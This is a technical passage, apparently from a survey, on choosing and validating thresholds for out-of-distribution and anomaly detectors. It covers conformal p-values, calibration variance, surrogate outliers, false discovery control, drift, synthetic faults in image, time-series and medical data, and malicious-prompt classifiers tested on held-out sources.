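Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied a version of this rule that comes with an exact guarantee. It compares the score of a new input $x$ with the scores of $n$ held-out ID images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, called the calibration set:

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s(x_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The detector flags $x$ if $p(x)\le\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate the developer will tolerate. Suppose there are 99 calibration images and three score at least as high as the new input. Then $p = 4/100 = 0.04$, and the detector flags the input at $\alpha = 5\%$. If seven score at least as high, $p = 0.08$ and the detector accepts it. With fewer than 19 calibration images, $p$ can't fall to 5%, so the detector never flags anything at this $\alpha$.

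If the new input is ID, the probability that $p(x)\le\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, because the input is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. With 100 places, for example, it has a 5% chance of being in the top five. This holds for any score and any network.

It does require *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the calibration images and the new input is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this, but successive video frames don't. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses the same problem in robotics, where each step of a movement depends on the steps before it, by treating a whole trajectory as one calibration example. The guarantee then applies to new trajectories.

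The guarantee does not limit how many novel inputs the detector misses. A detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy it too, flagging 5% of ID inputs and missing 95% of novel ones. Real detectors generally do better, but not always by much. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) cites miss rates of 60% to 96% on the OpenOOD benchmark at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) gives a range of 32% to 91% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

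#### One calibration set

The false alarm guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the true rate for a developer's own set may be higher or lower. Across sets, the true rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. At $\alpha = 5\%$, its standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points with 100 calibration images, 0.7 with 1,000 and 0.2 with 10,000.

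In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) tested how the false alarm rate varies with the calibration set. They split the extra SVHN images of house numbers into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. On each set they chose a threshold for a 10% false alarm rate, then measured the actual rate on the other images, about 520,000. The 53 rates varied in line with conformal prediction theory.

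Bates and colleagues derived a correction that protects against an unlucky calibration set. It raises the p-values so that the calibration set has a chosen probability, such as 90%, of keeping the false alarm rate within the limit at every $\alpha$. With 1,000 calibration images, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. The detector then flags fewer images, so it misses more outliers.

### Misclassified images as stand-in outliers

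A classifier's mistakes give some information about missed outliers. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) set the threshold by treating misclassified in-distribution images as if they were outliers.

Their detector uses a network with an additional output, a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. During training, the network can lower $c$ to get part of the right answer. If $p$ is its vector of class probabilities and $y$ is the correct answer, the loss uses

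$$p' = c\,p+(1-c)\,y$$

in place of $p$, plus a penalty of $-\lambda\log c$. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.2. With $c = 1$ the loss is 1.61, and with $c = 0.5$ it is 0.51 plus a penalty of 0.69, or 1.20, so asking for help pays off. If the correct class already has a probability of 0.9, the same request raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.74. The network therefore learns to lower $c$ on images it is likely to get wrong, and $1-c$ serves as the anomaly score.

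DeVries and Taylor set the threshold at the value that best separates correctly classified from misclassified held-out ID images, weighting both kinds of error equally. They tested this method with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and a mixture of TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN photographs as the outliers. The table shows the detection error with the threshold set first on real outliers and then on misclassified images.

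| Network | Softmax score | Learned confidence |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 11.6% → 11.8% | 10.9% → 12.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 12.4% → 12.5% | 9.7% → 10.6% |
| VGG13 | 11.7% → 12.3% | 9.1% → 10.8% |

The loss is small, especially for the softmax score, but it changes which score is better on the DenseNet. Learned confidence is better there only when the threshold is set with real outliers.

In every test, the threshold flagged more inputs than the best threshold for the real outliers would have. Misclassified images come from the ID data, so they act as a close surrogate, which lowers the threshold when misses and false alarms have equal weight.

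The threshold works for novel inputs that the detector scores as at least as anomalous as the classifier's own errors. The photographs in this test met that condition on average. The left-out plankton described at the start are harder to detect because the classifier gave 28% of them a confidence above 0.90. If most of its errors on known plankton have confidence below 0.90, a threshold fitted to those errors will accept many of the left-out plankton.

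The method also works better for some scores than others. Confidence scores are designed to reflect likely errors, but the Mahalanobis detector relies mostly on directions in feature space that the classifier hardly uses. A misclassified image may look normal in those directions, and then it doesn't help set the threshold.

Accurate classifiers also make few errors that can stand in for outliers. The networks with learned confidence misclassified 3.5% to 5.4% of CIFAR-10 test images, so 1,000 held-out images would yield only 35 to 54 stand-ins.

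### Score parameters from ID data alone

ID data can also replace outliers in choosing some score parameters, though without a guarantee. Hsu and colleagues did this for ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. They fixed ODIN's temperature at 1,000 and gave all layers of the Mahalanobis detector equal weight. That left the size of the pixel shift, $\varepsilon$. With the sign arranged so that higher means more anomalous, their rule is

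$$\varepsilon^*=\arg\min_\varepsilon\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{ID validation}} s(\tilde x_\varepsilon)$$

where $\tilde x_\varepsilon$ is the shifted image. They try six values from 0.0025 to 0.08 and keep the one that makes ID images look most familiar.

The rule assumes that the shift helps ID images more than outliers, but the formula includes no check for this. With the Mahalanobis detector, a small shift can help outliers more, as Kamoi and Kobayashi found for house numbers.

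The table compares AUROC after tuning on each outlier set, as Lee and colleagues reported it, with AUROC after the ID-only procedure. All the networks are DenseNets.

| ID data | Outliers | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, shrunken | 98.5% → 90.1% | 98.8% → 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, shrunken | 99.2% → 92.9% | 99.3% → 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.5% → 89.6% | 98.1% → 98.0% |
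| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunken | 85.2% → 91.1% | 97.4% → 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, shrunken | 85.5% → 93.0% | 98.0% → 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.8% → 85.6% | 97.2% → 89.9% |

ODIN did better without the test outliers in two of the CIFAR-100 rows, which is suspicious because tuning on those outliers should hardly do worse than tuning without them. The two columns of results come from separately trained networks, which probably explains part of every difference. The Mahalanobis detector lost at most 1.4 points in five of the six rows. Its ID-only results are also within two points of those that Lee and colleagues got on a DenseNet by tuning with FGSM images, so equal weights were about as good as weights fitted to adversarial images.

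Equal weights failed on larger photographs. Hsu and colleagues trained a network on photographs of 173 classes from DomainNet, which shows the same 345 kinds of object in several visual styles, and used photographs of the other 172 classes as outliers. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 54%, ODIN 70%, and the plain softmax score 75%. Tuning on in-distribution data alone avoids fitting the wrong outliers, but it doesn't show whether the score itself detects outliers poorly.

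Macêdo and colleagues object that Hsu and colleagues used the same CIFAR images to choose $\varepsilon$ and to represent the ID data in the final test, which may have inflated the results. They argue that the validation images should have been taken from the training set, even though this would have lowered accuracy somewhat. The procedural objection is fair, but choosing among six values based on an average over many images allows little overfitting. The unchecked assumption about outliers seems to be the greater risk.

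#### Detectors with no parameters to tune

Some detectors avoid the question by having no score parameters to tune after training, like the cosine score described earlier. Macêdo and colleagues' own method, IsoMax, replaces the usual training loss. Each class gets a learned point in feature space, and the logit for a class is minus the distance $d_k$ from the image's features to that point. Training multiplies the logits by 10, and the finished network drops this factor:

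$$\text{training: } p_k\propto e^{-10\,d_k},\qquad \text{use: } p_k\propto e^{-d_k}$$

The finished network then spreads its probabilities widely, and their entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, is the anomaly score. Macêdo and colleagues chose the factor of 10 after experiments that included outliers, but detection worked about as well with larger values.

Compared with the softmax score on an ordinary network, IsoMax raised the AUROC on house numbers from 80.1% to 88.6% for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, and kept classification accuracy at 77.5%. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the miss rate on house numbers only fell from 79% to 77%, so the AUROC gain came almost entirely from other thresholds. On LSUN, the miss rate at the same threshold fell from 81% to 37%. A developer with only ID data would set the same threshold for both datasets and couldn't know which result to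 expect.

### When novel inputs are rare

Even a low false alarm rate can swamp the real detections. Suppose one input in 1,000 is novel, and a detector has a 5% false alarm rate and catches 80% of novel inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are novel and the detector catches 80 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ID inputs, so only 80 of 5,075 alarms, or 1.6%, are real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is novel, the share of real alarms is

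$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\text{miss rate})}{\pi\,(1-\text{miss rate})+(1-\pi)\times\text{false alarm rate}}$$

AUROC doesn't depend on $\pi$, and *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that AUROC can be misleading when the two classes have different base rates.

For half the alarms to be real at the same 80% detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to be 0.08%. A conformal p-value can't get that low with fewer than 1,248 calibration images. With only about that many, the threshold depends on the single highest ID score, and the true false alarm rate could easily be twice the target. Detection would also get worse. In the one-dimensional example, lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.08% reduces the share of novel inputs caught from 64% to 12%.

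The right compromise depends on what the errors cost. If a miss costs $c$ times as much as a false alarm, the threshold should minimise

$$(1-\pi)\times\text{false alarm rate}+\pi\,c\times\text{miss rate}$$

Detection error, which DeVries and Taylor minimised, gives equal weight to the miss rate and the false alarm rate. If one input in 1,000 is novel, equal weighting treats a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be reasonable for a medical scan but absurd for a photo app.

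Minimising the cost requires the miss rate, which we can't estimate from ID data. A limit on false alarms is easier to turn into a threshold. If staff can check 50 false alarms a day and 10,000 ID inputs arrive daily, the false-alarm rate $\alpha$ should be 0.5%.

#### Limiting the share of false alarms

When inputs arrive in batches, a developer can limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values in a batch from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure keeps this rate at or below $\alpha$ for conformal p-values, even though they all use the same calibration set and so are not independent.

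Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, demonstrate the procedure on Shuttle, a standard anomaly detection dataset. With 1,000 calibration examples, the detector caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false, against a target of 20%.

Novel inputs are harder to detect when they are rare. In a batch of 1,000 with one novel input and a target of 10%, that input needs a p-value of at most 0.0001 to be flagged on its own, which requires at least 9,999 calibration images. With ten novel inputs in the batch, each would need a p-value of at most 0.001, and 999 images could be enough. The procedure stays within the 10% target in both cases, but with too little calibration data it does so by flagging nothing.

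### Testing a fixed threshold

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend that evaluators fix one threshold in advance, using ID data or a separate validation set of outliers, and report the errors at that threshold for every test set. They also propose a measure called the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). For scores between 0 and 1, AUTC is the average of the areas under two curves, the false alarm rate and the miss rate, each plotted against the threshold, and lower values are better.

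One study compared ODIN with SNGP, a network whose output layer approximates a Gaussian process, using CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution (ID) data. One threshold accepts 95% of ID images. The other uses CIFAR-100 as a surrogate for outliers and is set so that the share of ID images rejected equals the share of CIFAR-100 images accepted.

| Outliers | Detector | AUROC | AUTC | Misses, ID threshold | Misses, CIFAR-100 threshold |
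|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | ODIN | 99.1% | 33.6% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| TinyImageNet | SNGP | 97.4% | 26.4% | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| LSUN | ODIN | 97.9% | 35.2% | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| LSUN | SNGP | 99.1% | 16.1% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| SVHN | ODIN | 89.9% | 40.4% | 50.9% | 17.0% |
| SVHN | SNGP | 99.1% | 18.3% | 5.0% | 0.8% |

The threshold set on the CIFAR-100 surrogate misses fewer outliers than the ID threshold, but it raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% for ODIN and to 16% for SNGP.

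The fixed-threshold columns are more informative than AUTC. On TinyImageNet, AUTC favours SNGP, although SNGP misses three times as many outliers as ODIN at the same false alarm rate. The formula explains why. The area under the false alarm curve equals the mean ID score, and the area under the miss curve equals one minus the mean outlier score, so

$$\text{AUTC}=\tfrac12\big(1+\bar s_{\text{ID}}-\bar s_{\text{OOD}}\big)$$

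AUTC therefore measures only the gap between two averages. Stretching the score scale can improve AUTC without changing the achievable pairs of error rates. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and advise reporting AUTC with the errors at a fixed threshold.

Fixed-threshold results still depend on the size of the test set. Novello and colleagues propose corrected versions of AUROC and the false alarm rate that, with high probability, do not overstate the detector's performance. These would suit a safety certificate better than best estimates would.

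### Updating the threshold after deployment

Once a detector is in use, real novel inputs begin to arrive, and people can label them. Vishwakarma and colleagues use these labels to control the miss rate directly. (They call it the false positive rate, since ID is their positive class.) Their system works as follows:

1. At first it flags everything, and an expert labels every input.
2. Later, the expert labels every flagged input and a random 20% of the accepted ones.
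3. The system estimates the miss rate at each possible threshold from the novel inputs found so far. A novel input that it had accepted counts five times, to make up for the four in five that nobody checked.
4. It sets the highest threshold at which the estimated miss rate plus a safety margin is at most 5%.

The margin shrinks as labelled novel inputs accumulate. It has to hold at all times and for all thresholds at once, because the system keeps checking and changing its threshold. Without the margin, the miss rate went over the limit in the experiments.

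The table shows how long the system had to flag everything in a simulation, averaged over ten runs. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Share of inputs that are novel | Inputs before the system could accept any | Novel inputs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |

The system needs about 354 novel inputs, however rare they are. If one input in 1,000 is novel, an expert would have to label about 354,000 inputs before the detector saved any work. The figure of 354 depends on a margin whose constants Vishwakarma and colleagues chose by simulation. The margin in their proof would fall to 5% only after more than 8,000 novel inputs.

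Yamada and colleagues update the score as well as the threshold. They start from an existing score, such as the energy score, and later replace it with a small neural network trained to separate ID data from the novel inputs found so far. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and 20% of inputs novel, both this method and updating the threshold alone kept the miss rate below 5%. When both started from the energy score, their method eventually accepted over 40% more ID images, though it accepted fewer early on because its safety margin is wider. The proof covers a more careful variant of the algorithm than the one in the experiments.

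This is matched tuning on the real outliers, and it has the usual weakness when the outliers change. After 50,000 inputs, Yamada and colleagues switched the novel images from scenes to CIFAR-100. The miss rate rose above 5% with both approaches, and at first it rose further with the updated score, which had been fitted to scenes. Both recovered as new labels came in. Switching from near-OOD to far-OOD images did not push the miss rate above 5%.

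Using only recent labels speeds up recovery but limits how small the safety margin can get. For critical uses, Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest a more cautious response: flagging everything again once the labels show the miss rate has exceeded the limit. Both systems assume the expert's labels are correct.

### When the ID data drift

ID data can change too, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a camera has to work in winter. If the developer set the threshold using labelled novel inputs, the miss rate stays the same, since it doesn't depend on ID data, but more ID inputs may go to the expert. A threshold based on ID data loses its false alarm guarantee, because the old calibration images and the new inputs are no longer exchangeable. In the one-dimensional example, if the ID scores rise by half a standard deviation, the false alarm rate goes from 5% to 13%.

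The effect can be large. In the DomainNet experiment, Hsu and colleagues' own detector, with its threshold set to accept 95% of the known photographs, flagged 37.5% of sketches of the known classes but only 14% of photographs of unknown classes, so it missed most of the new objects. If the developer regards a sketch of a known object as ID, the change of style raises the false-alarm rate to more than seven times the intended 5%.

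A developer can watch for drift by checking whether the p-values of incoming inputs stay evenly spread between 0 and 1. Hennhöfer and colleagues discuss conformal martingales, running statistics that turn this check into a test for change over time. But a surplus of low p-values could mean either that the ID data have drifted or that more novel inputs are arriving, and the developer needs labels to distinguish the two.

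Recalibrating on recent unlabeled inputs is risky for the same reason. If 2% of those inputs are novel and all of the novel ones score in the top 5%, a threshold that flags the top 5% of inputs flags only about 3% of ID inputs. The threshold is then higher than the developer intended, so the detector misses more novel inputs.

#### Reweighting the calibration set

If the developer knows how the ID data have changed, weights can correct the p-values. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) gives the example of detecting adversarial prompts to a language model when the harmless reference prompts come from an unrepresentative group of users. The weight $w(x)$ is how much more common inputs like $x$ are in deployment than in the calibration data:

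$$p(x)=\frac{w(x)+\sum_{i:\,s(x_i)\ge s(x)}w(x_i)}{w(x)+\sum_i w(x_i)}$$

Suppose a calibration set has 900 daytime and 100 night-time images, but half the images in deployment are night-time. Night images get a weight of 5 and day images a weight of 0.56. A new night image has a lower score than 30 of the night images and 10 of the day images. Its ordinary p-value is 41/1001, or 0.04, so the detector flags it at $\alpha = 5\%$. Its weighted p-value is 0.16, so with weighting the detector accepts the image.

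The correction assumes that night images look the same as before and only their share has changed. It also makes the calibration set less informative, because a few heavily weighted images dominate. The 1,000 images in this example have an effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, of about 360. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also loses its guarantee, because weighted p-values can depend on one another in ways that its proof does not allow. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) points to Jin and Candès's weighted conformalized selection as a replacement that restores control of the share of alarms that are false.

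## Synthetic outliers in industrial, medical, time-series and text data

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers and public photograph collections. Factories, hospitals and server operators usually have plenty of normal data, few recorded faults and no public dataset that resembles those faults. Many developers therefore make synthetic faults by altering normal data. Several of the studies below use these synthetic faults to choose between whole detectors, which is a form of tuning where the setting is the choice of detector.

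### Choosing a detector for images

Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, select a detector using only a small set of normal images, sometimes as few as ten. They turn some of these images into synthetic anomalies, measure how well each candidate detector separates the anomalies from the remaining normal images, and keep the candidate with the highest AUROC.

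The synthetic anomalies came from two methods. CutPaste copies a random patch of an image onto another part of the same image. The other method uses a diffusion model, a general-purpose image generator, to blend the content of one normal image with the style of another. The blended images have realistic textures and backgrounds but often a distorted subject.

The candidates were ten pretrained networks, each scoring an image by its distance to the three nearest normal images. Fung and colleagues tested the choices on 329 tasks. In 302 of them, one species of bird or flower was normal and other species were anomalies. In the other 27, the normal images showed flawless industrial products from the MVTec-AD and VisA datasets, and the anomalies were real defects. The table shows the AUROC of the chosen network on the hardest species or defect type in each task.

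| Network chosen by | Birds | Flowers | MVTec-AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always taking the largest | 65.3% | 95.6% | 71.6% | 63.6% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 67.4% | 96.6% | 71.6% | 63.6% |
| Diffusion anomalies | 73.7% | 96.7% | 67.0% | 64.3% |
| CutPaste anomalies | 74.3% | 94.5% | 67.8% | 67.4% |
| Real anomalies (upper limit) | 82.6% | 99.0% | 78.5% | 75.2% |

On birds, choosing a network with either kind of synthetic anomaly closes about half the gap between the largest network and the best possible choice. On MVTec-AD, both kinds do worse than taking the largest network, although Fung and colleagues write that their method beats such baselines in every setting. Selection with diffusion anomalies found the best network in 66 of the 200 bird tasks, compared with about 20 expected by chance. For industrial products, it found the best network in 4 of 27 tasks, compared with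 about 3 expected by chance.

The TinyImageNet photographs were too easy to detect to be a useful surrogate, with an AUROC near 100% in most cases. On both industrial collections, selecting a network with them gave the same results as using the largest network, so they probably selected that network every time. On MVTec-AD, this made the useless surrogate look better than the carefully designed ones.

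Plots of the network's features suggest why industrial defects are harder. Images of a different flower species lie some way from the normal images, as do the diffusion anomalies. A bent pin on a chip changes the image so little that it falls among the normal ones, where the CutPaste images also tend to lie. This fits the VisA results, where selecting with CutPaste worked best, but CutPaste didn't help on MVTec-AD. Fung and colleagues also calculated the total variation distance between the real and synthetic validation sets, hoping to guarantee the ranking of the candidates, but the resulting bound was too loose to be useful.

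Synthetic anomalies were more reliable for ranking networks on average than for choosing one for a particular task. When all other species counted as anomalies, using diffusion images ranked 42 of the 45 pairs of networks correctly for birds, with results averaged over the 200 tasks, but identified the best network in only 109 of those tasks. This makes synthetic anomalies good enough for a developer who wants one network for many similar jobs, but less so for a factory with a single product.

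### Matching the type and size of the anomaly

The match between synthetic and real anomalies matters even more when the synthetic ones train the detector. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) tested this on 420 tasks in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*. For 60 of those tasks they made the test anomalies themselves, so they knew exactly how well the training anomalies matched them.

One of their detectors is a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore an original image from an altered copy. The anomaly score is the difference between an image and the network's output. The network should leave a normal image almost unchanged. If a test image contains the kind of alteration used in training, the network removes the alteration, so the score is high. The table shows AUROC with CIFAR-10 images.

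| Alteration in training | Erased patch | Flipped image | Inverted colours | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased patch | 97.4% | 59.3% | 65.4% | 60.4% |
| Flipped image | 77.1% | 86.5% | 77.2% | 69.1% |
| Inverted colours | 74.6% | 66.3% | 97.0% | 69.0% |

The matching alteration always gave the best results, and it also did so for the two other types of detector tested. When the match was poor, training on synthetic anomalies often produced a worse detector than training without any.

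The size of the alteration also has to match that of the test anomalies. When the test anomalies were images with erased patches averaging 19% of the image's width, training with patches of about that width improved detection. Training with patches of 60% or more made detection worse than training with no alteration, even though the type of anomaly was right.

An improvement in average detection can hide worse detection of some anomalies. With aeroplanes as the normal class, training on rotated aeroplanes improved detection overall and made birds, frogs and deer easier to detect. But it made cars and trucks harder to detect, which had been easy to detect without synthetic anomalies. Yoo and colleagues compare this to the bias that Ye and colleagues found when they trained detectors on only some kinds of labelled anomalies.

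The last column of the table is closer to practice, because no simple alteration turns a cat into a truck. The best alteration in that column varied with the detector, but rotating or flipping images worked best overall. For industrial defects, cut-and-paste patches did better than rotation instead, with average AUROCs of 90.9% and 73.1% in earlier results cited by Yoo and colleagues. They object that many studies pick a different alteration for each test dataset without justifying it, which amounts to tuning on the test labels.

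Some later methods try to estimate how well a synthetic alteration matches the real anomalies from unlabelled data. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) assumes an unlabelled validation set that mixes normal images with real anomalies. In *DSV*, Yoo and others derive a validation loss that approximates the match, and report better choices than a range of baselines on 21 tasks. *TSA on AutoPilot*, by Deforce, Lee and colleagues, addresses the same problem for time series. A developer can use these methods only after some real anomalies have arrived, even if nobody has identified them.

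### Injecting faults into time series

A time-series detector looks for unusual stretches in a stream of measurements, such as a heartbeat or the load on a server. In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection*, Goswami, Challu and colleagues (2022) chose among 19 candidate detectors, made from five methods with several settings each. Nine of their ten datasets came from an archive of 250 series that includes heartbeats, breathing and air temperature, and the tenth contained measurements from 28 servers.

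They injected nine types of anomaly into copies of each series, one type at a time. These included added noise, a change of scale and a change of speed. Each type produces a separate ranking of the candidates. They measured quality by F1 at the best possible threshold, so the results don't show how to set one.

They also considered two signals that need no synthetic anomalies. One is a candidate detector's error in predicting or reconstructing the series. The other is its agreement with the other candidates, on the theory that good detectors resemble each other. For comparison, they used real labels for 20% of the series to choose a detector. The table shows how many of the ten datasets had a statistically significant difference.

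| Detector chosen by | Better than a random choice | Worse than a random choice | Worse than using labels | Worse than the best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Injected noise | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Injected change of scale | 8 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Five injected types, points added up | 4 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Most typical of the five rankings | 7 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Labels for 20% of the series | 4 | 0 | n/a | 7 |

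Choosing a detector by its prediction error requires no outliers, but on four datasets it did worse than choosing at random. A detector that reconstructs anomalies as accurately as normal data has a very low error but detects nothing. Agreement between candidate detectors was the worst of the three selection signals, probably because bad detectors can also agree with each other.

Goswami and colleagues combine rankings by giving a detector 18 points for each first place, 17 for each second place and so on. A detector ranked third three times gets 48 points and beats one ranked first, first and tenth, which gets 45. They prove that the chance of putting two detectors in the wrong order shrinks as the number of rankings grows, provided the rankings are independent and each is better than random. Rankings of the same detectors on the same series may well share errors, which would violate independence,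 and in the experiments adding up the points did worse than using injected noise or scale changes alone. The most successful combination keeps only the ranking that agrees best with the others.

The procedure could include prediction error and agreement, but the combined results use only five types of injection. Goswami and colleagues chose those five because they performed best in a preliminary round scored with real labels on all the datasets. They propose using the same five on new data, but this would need testing on other datasets. Matching the labelled baseline is also a modest result, since that baseline beat a random choice on only four datasets.

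Knowing the likely fault seems to help choose which anomalies to inject. Injecting speed changes worked well for breathing data, where slowed breathing can indicate sleep apnoea. Injecting noise worked well for air temperature data, but the archive's sensor failures are simulated, so this result is partly a case of one synthetic anomaly standing in for another. The archive's makers also added noise or distortion to 100 of its 250 series.

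### Tuning on red ink and meeting black ink

Medical images often contain artefacts, such as a surgeon's pen marks, that the classifier's developers left out of the training data. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors on such artefacts. Their main classifier labels skin lesions as malignant or benign and was trained only on photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts. They treat a lesion with ink beside it as OOD, although it is in-distribution by OpenOOD's label-based definition. The classifier's accuracy fell by about 20 points on images with purple ink and 9 on images with black ink, which supports their choice.

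Most detectors found an artefact more easily when its colour was similar to the lesion's reddish colour. For KNN, the nearest-neighbour detector, the AUROC was 85.6% on red ink and 70.1% on green, purple and black ink. Across the two kinds of real artefact, ink and colour charts, detectors that use the network's internal features lost 7.1 points on average when the colour differed from the lesion's, compared with 1.5 points for detectors based mainly on the network's outputs.

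The ink comparison includes only 22 images with red ink. On colour charts, with hundreds of images in each group, KNN lost less than a point. However, when the researchers recoloured red, orange and yellow charts black, its AUROC dropped from 91.3% to 85.9%, so colour matters for charts too.

An experiment with chest X-rays gives stronger evidence about the cause. Anthony and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright on an X-ray, and then added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was about 6 points higher for the brightest squares than for the darkest. After they darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the classifier, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones, by about 4 points. How hard an artefact is to detect therefore depends partly on which features the classifier has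 learned to use.

Their explanation is that colour varies a lot in the training images. The Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to whatever varies a lot in training, so even a large change of colour may add little to the score. In a skin classifier, the feature directions most sensitive to an artefact's colour tended to have high variance, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC also varied considerably depending on which of 66 possible positions in a ResNet-18 supplied the features. For at least one of these positions, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. Anthony and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the best layer for detecting one artefact was the worst for another.

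They chose the best settings separately for each artefact, which is matched tuning, so their results leave out the further loss from using the wrong layer. A developer who picks the layer on red ink would match their red-ink result and at best match their black-ink result, so the gap between the colours can only stay the same or grow.

Such a developer would also underestimate the miss rate, since a threshold that catches most red ink may miss much of the black ink. Black ink would be the safer surrogate, although it looks less like anything in the training images. Since hospitals know what pens they use, the simplest precaution is to include every colour in the surrogate set and check the miss rate for each one separately.

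A correction learned from one artefact can help with another if both vary in the same way. Anthony and colleagues used colour charts to find the five feature directions that best distinguished lesion-like colours from others, then removed them. This narrowed the gap in detection performance between ink colours for several detectors. Randomly varying the colours of the training images was less reliable, and the strong version lowered classification accuracy by 5.5 points.

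### Text from sources left out of training

In text, two datasets are often easier to tell apart than normal and anomalous inputs. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied classifiers that flag malicious prompts to a language model. Each is a logistic regression on the language model's internal activations, trained on labelled malicious and benign prompts, so it resembles the binary classifier in OD-test more than a post-hoc detector with a few settings.

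Fomin collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and compared two ways of testing a classifier. Ordinary cross-validation mixes the datasets, so the classifier trains on other prompts from the same sources as the test prompts. The stricter method excludes a whole dataset from training and uses it as the test set. With the language model Llama-3.1-8B, switching to the stricter method lowered the AUROC from 99.6% to 91.2%. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

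Accuracy on individual sources varied much more. When a source was left out, accuracy on it fell by 1.2 points in one case and 25.4 in another. On a set of ordinary, harmless company emails, the false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier can get the answer right by recognising the dataset, much as black frames identified some of the outlier images. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source from the same kind of activations with 89% accuracy. But Fomin doesn't conclude that such shortcuts cause the whole drop, because removing the ones he found in a related classifier barely changed its results. Seven standard remedies changed accuracy on left-out datasets by −1.75 to +0.7 points.

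A simpler detector, based on Mahalanobis distances to the average malicious prompt and the average harmless prompt, raised false alarms on only 7.3% of the emails when they were left out. But its overall accuracy on left-out sources was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for logistic regression.

The threshold also transfers badly. The best threshold for a left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Setting it on harmless text alone doesn't solve this, because harmless text also varies by source. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate on 200 curated instructions. On prompts from real chatbot users, one detector's false alarm rate was 12% to 27%, depending on the language model. Chance variation from using 200 calibration prompts has a standard deviation of only about 1.5 percentage points. Recalibrating on real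 users' prompts improved control of the false alarm rate.

*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found a similar failure in a detector of machine-written text. The detector was trained on nine kinds of writing and tested on a tenth kind, where it labelled most of the human-written text as machine-written at a usable threshold. Over 99% of its probabilities were below 0.05 or above 0.95, so moving the threshold within that range would have changed fewer than 1% of its decisions.

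### Describing the faults in advance

The fields differ in how much a developer can say about an anomaly before seeing one. A doctor can name slowed breathing as a likely fault, and an engineer can inject it at several speeds. Hospital staff know that pen marks will turn up, but not in which colours. Factory inspectors know that defects tend to be small and local, which favours pasted patches over rotated images. Selection using patches still worked poorly on MVTec-AD, so the surrogate also has to cover the sizes, positions and materials of the defects that inspectors expect. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), which studies faulty sounds inside electric vehicles, likewise treats synthetic anomalies as a proxy of limited use when real faults differ much from the injected ones.

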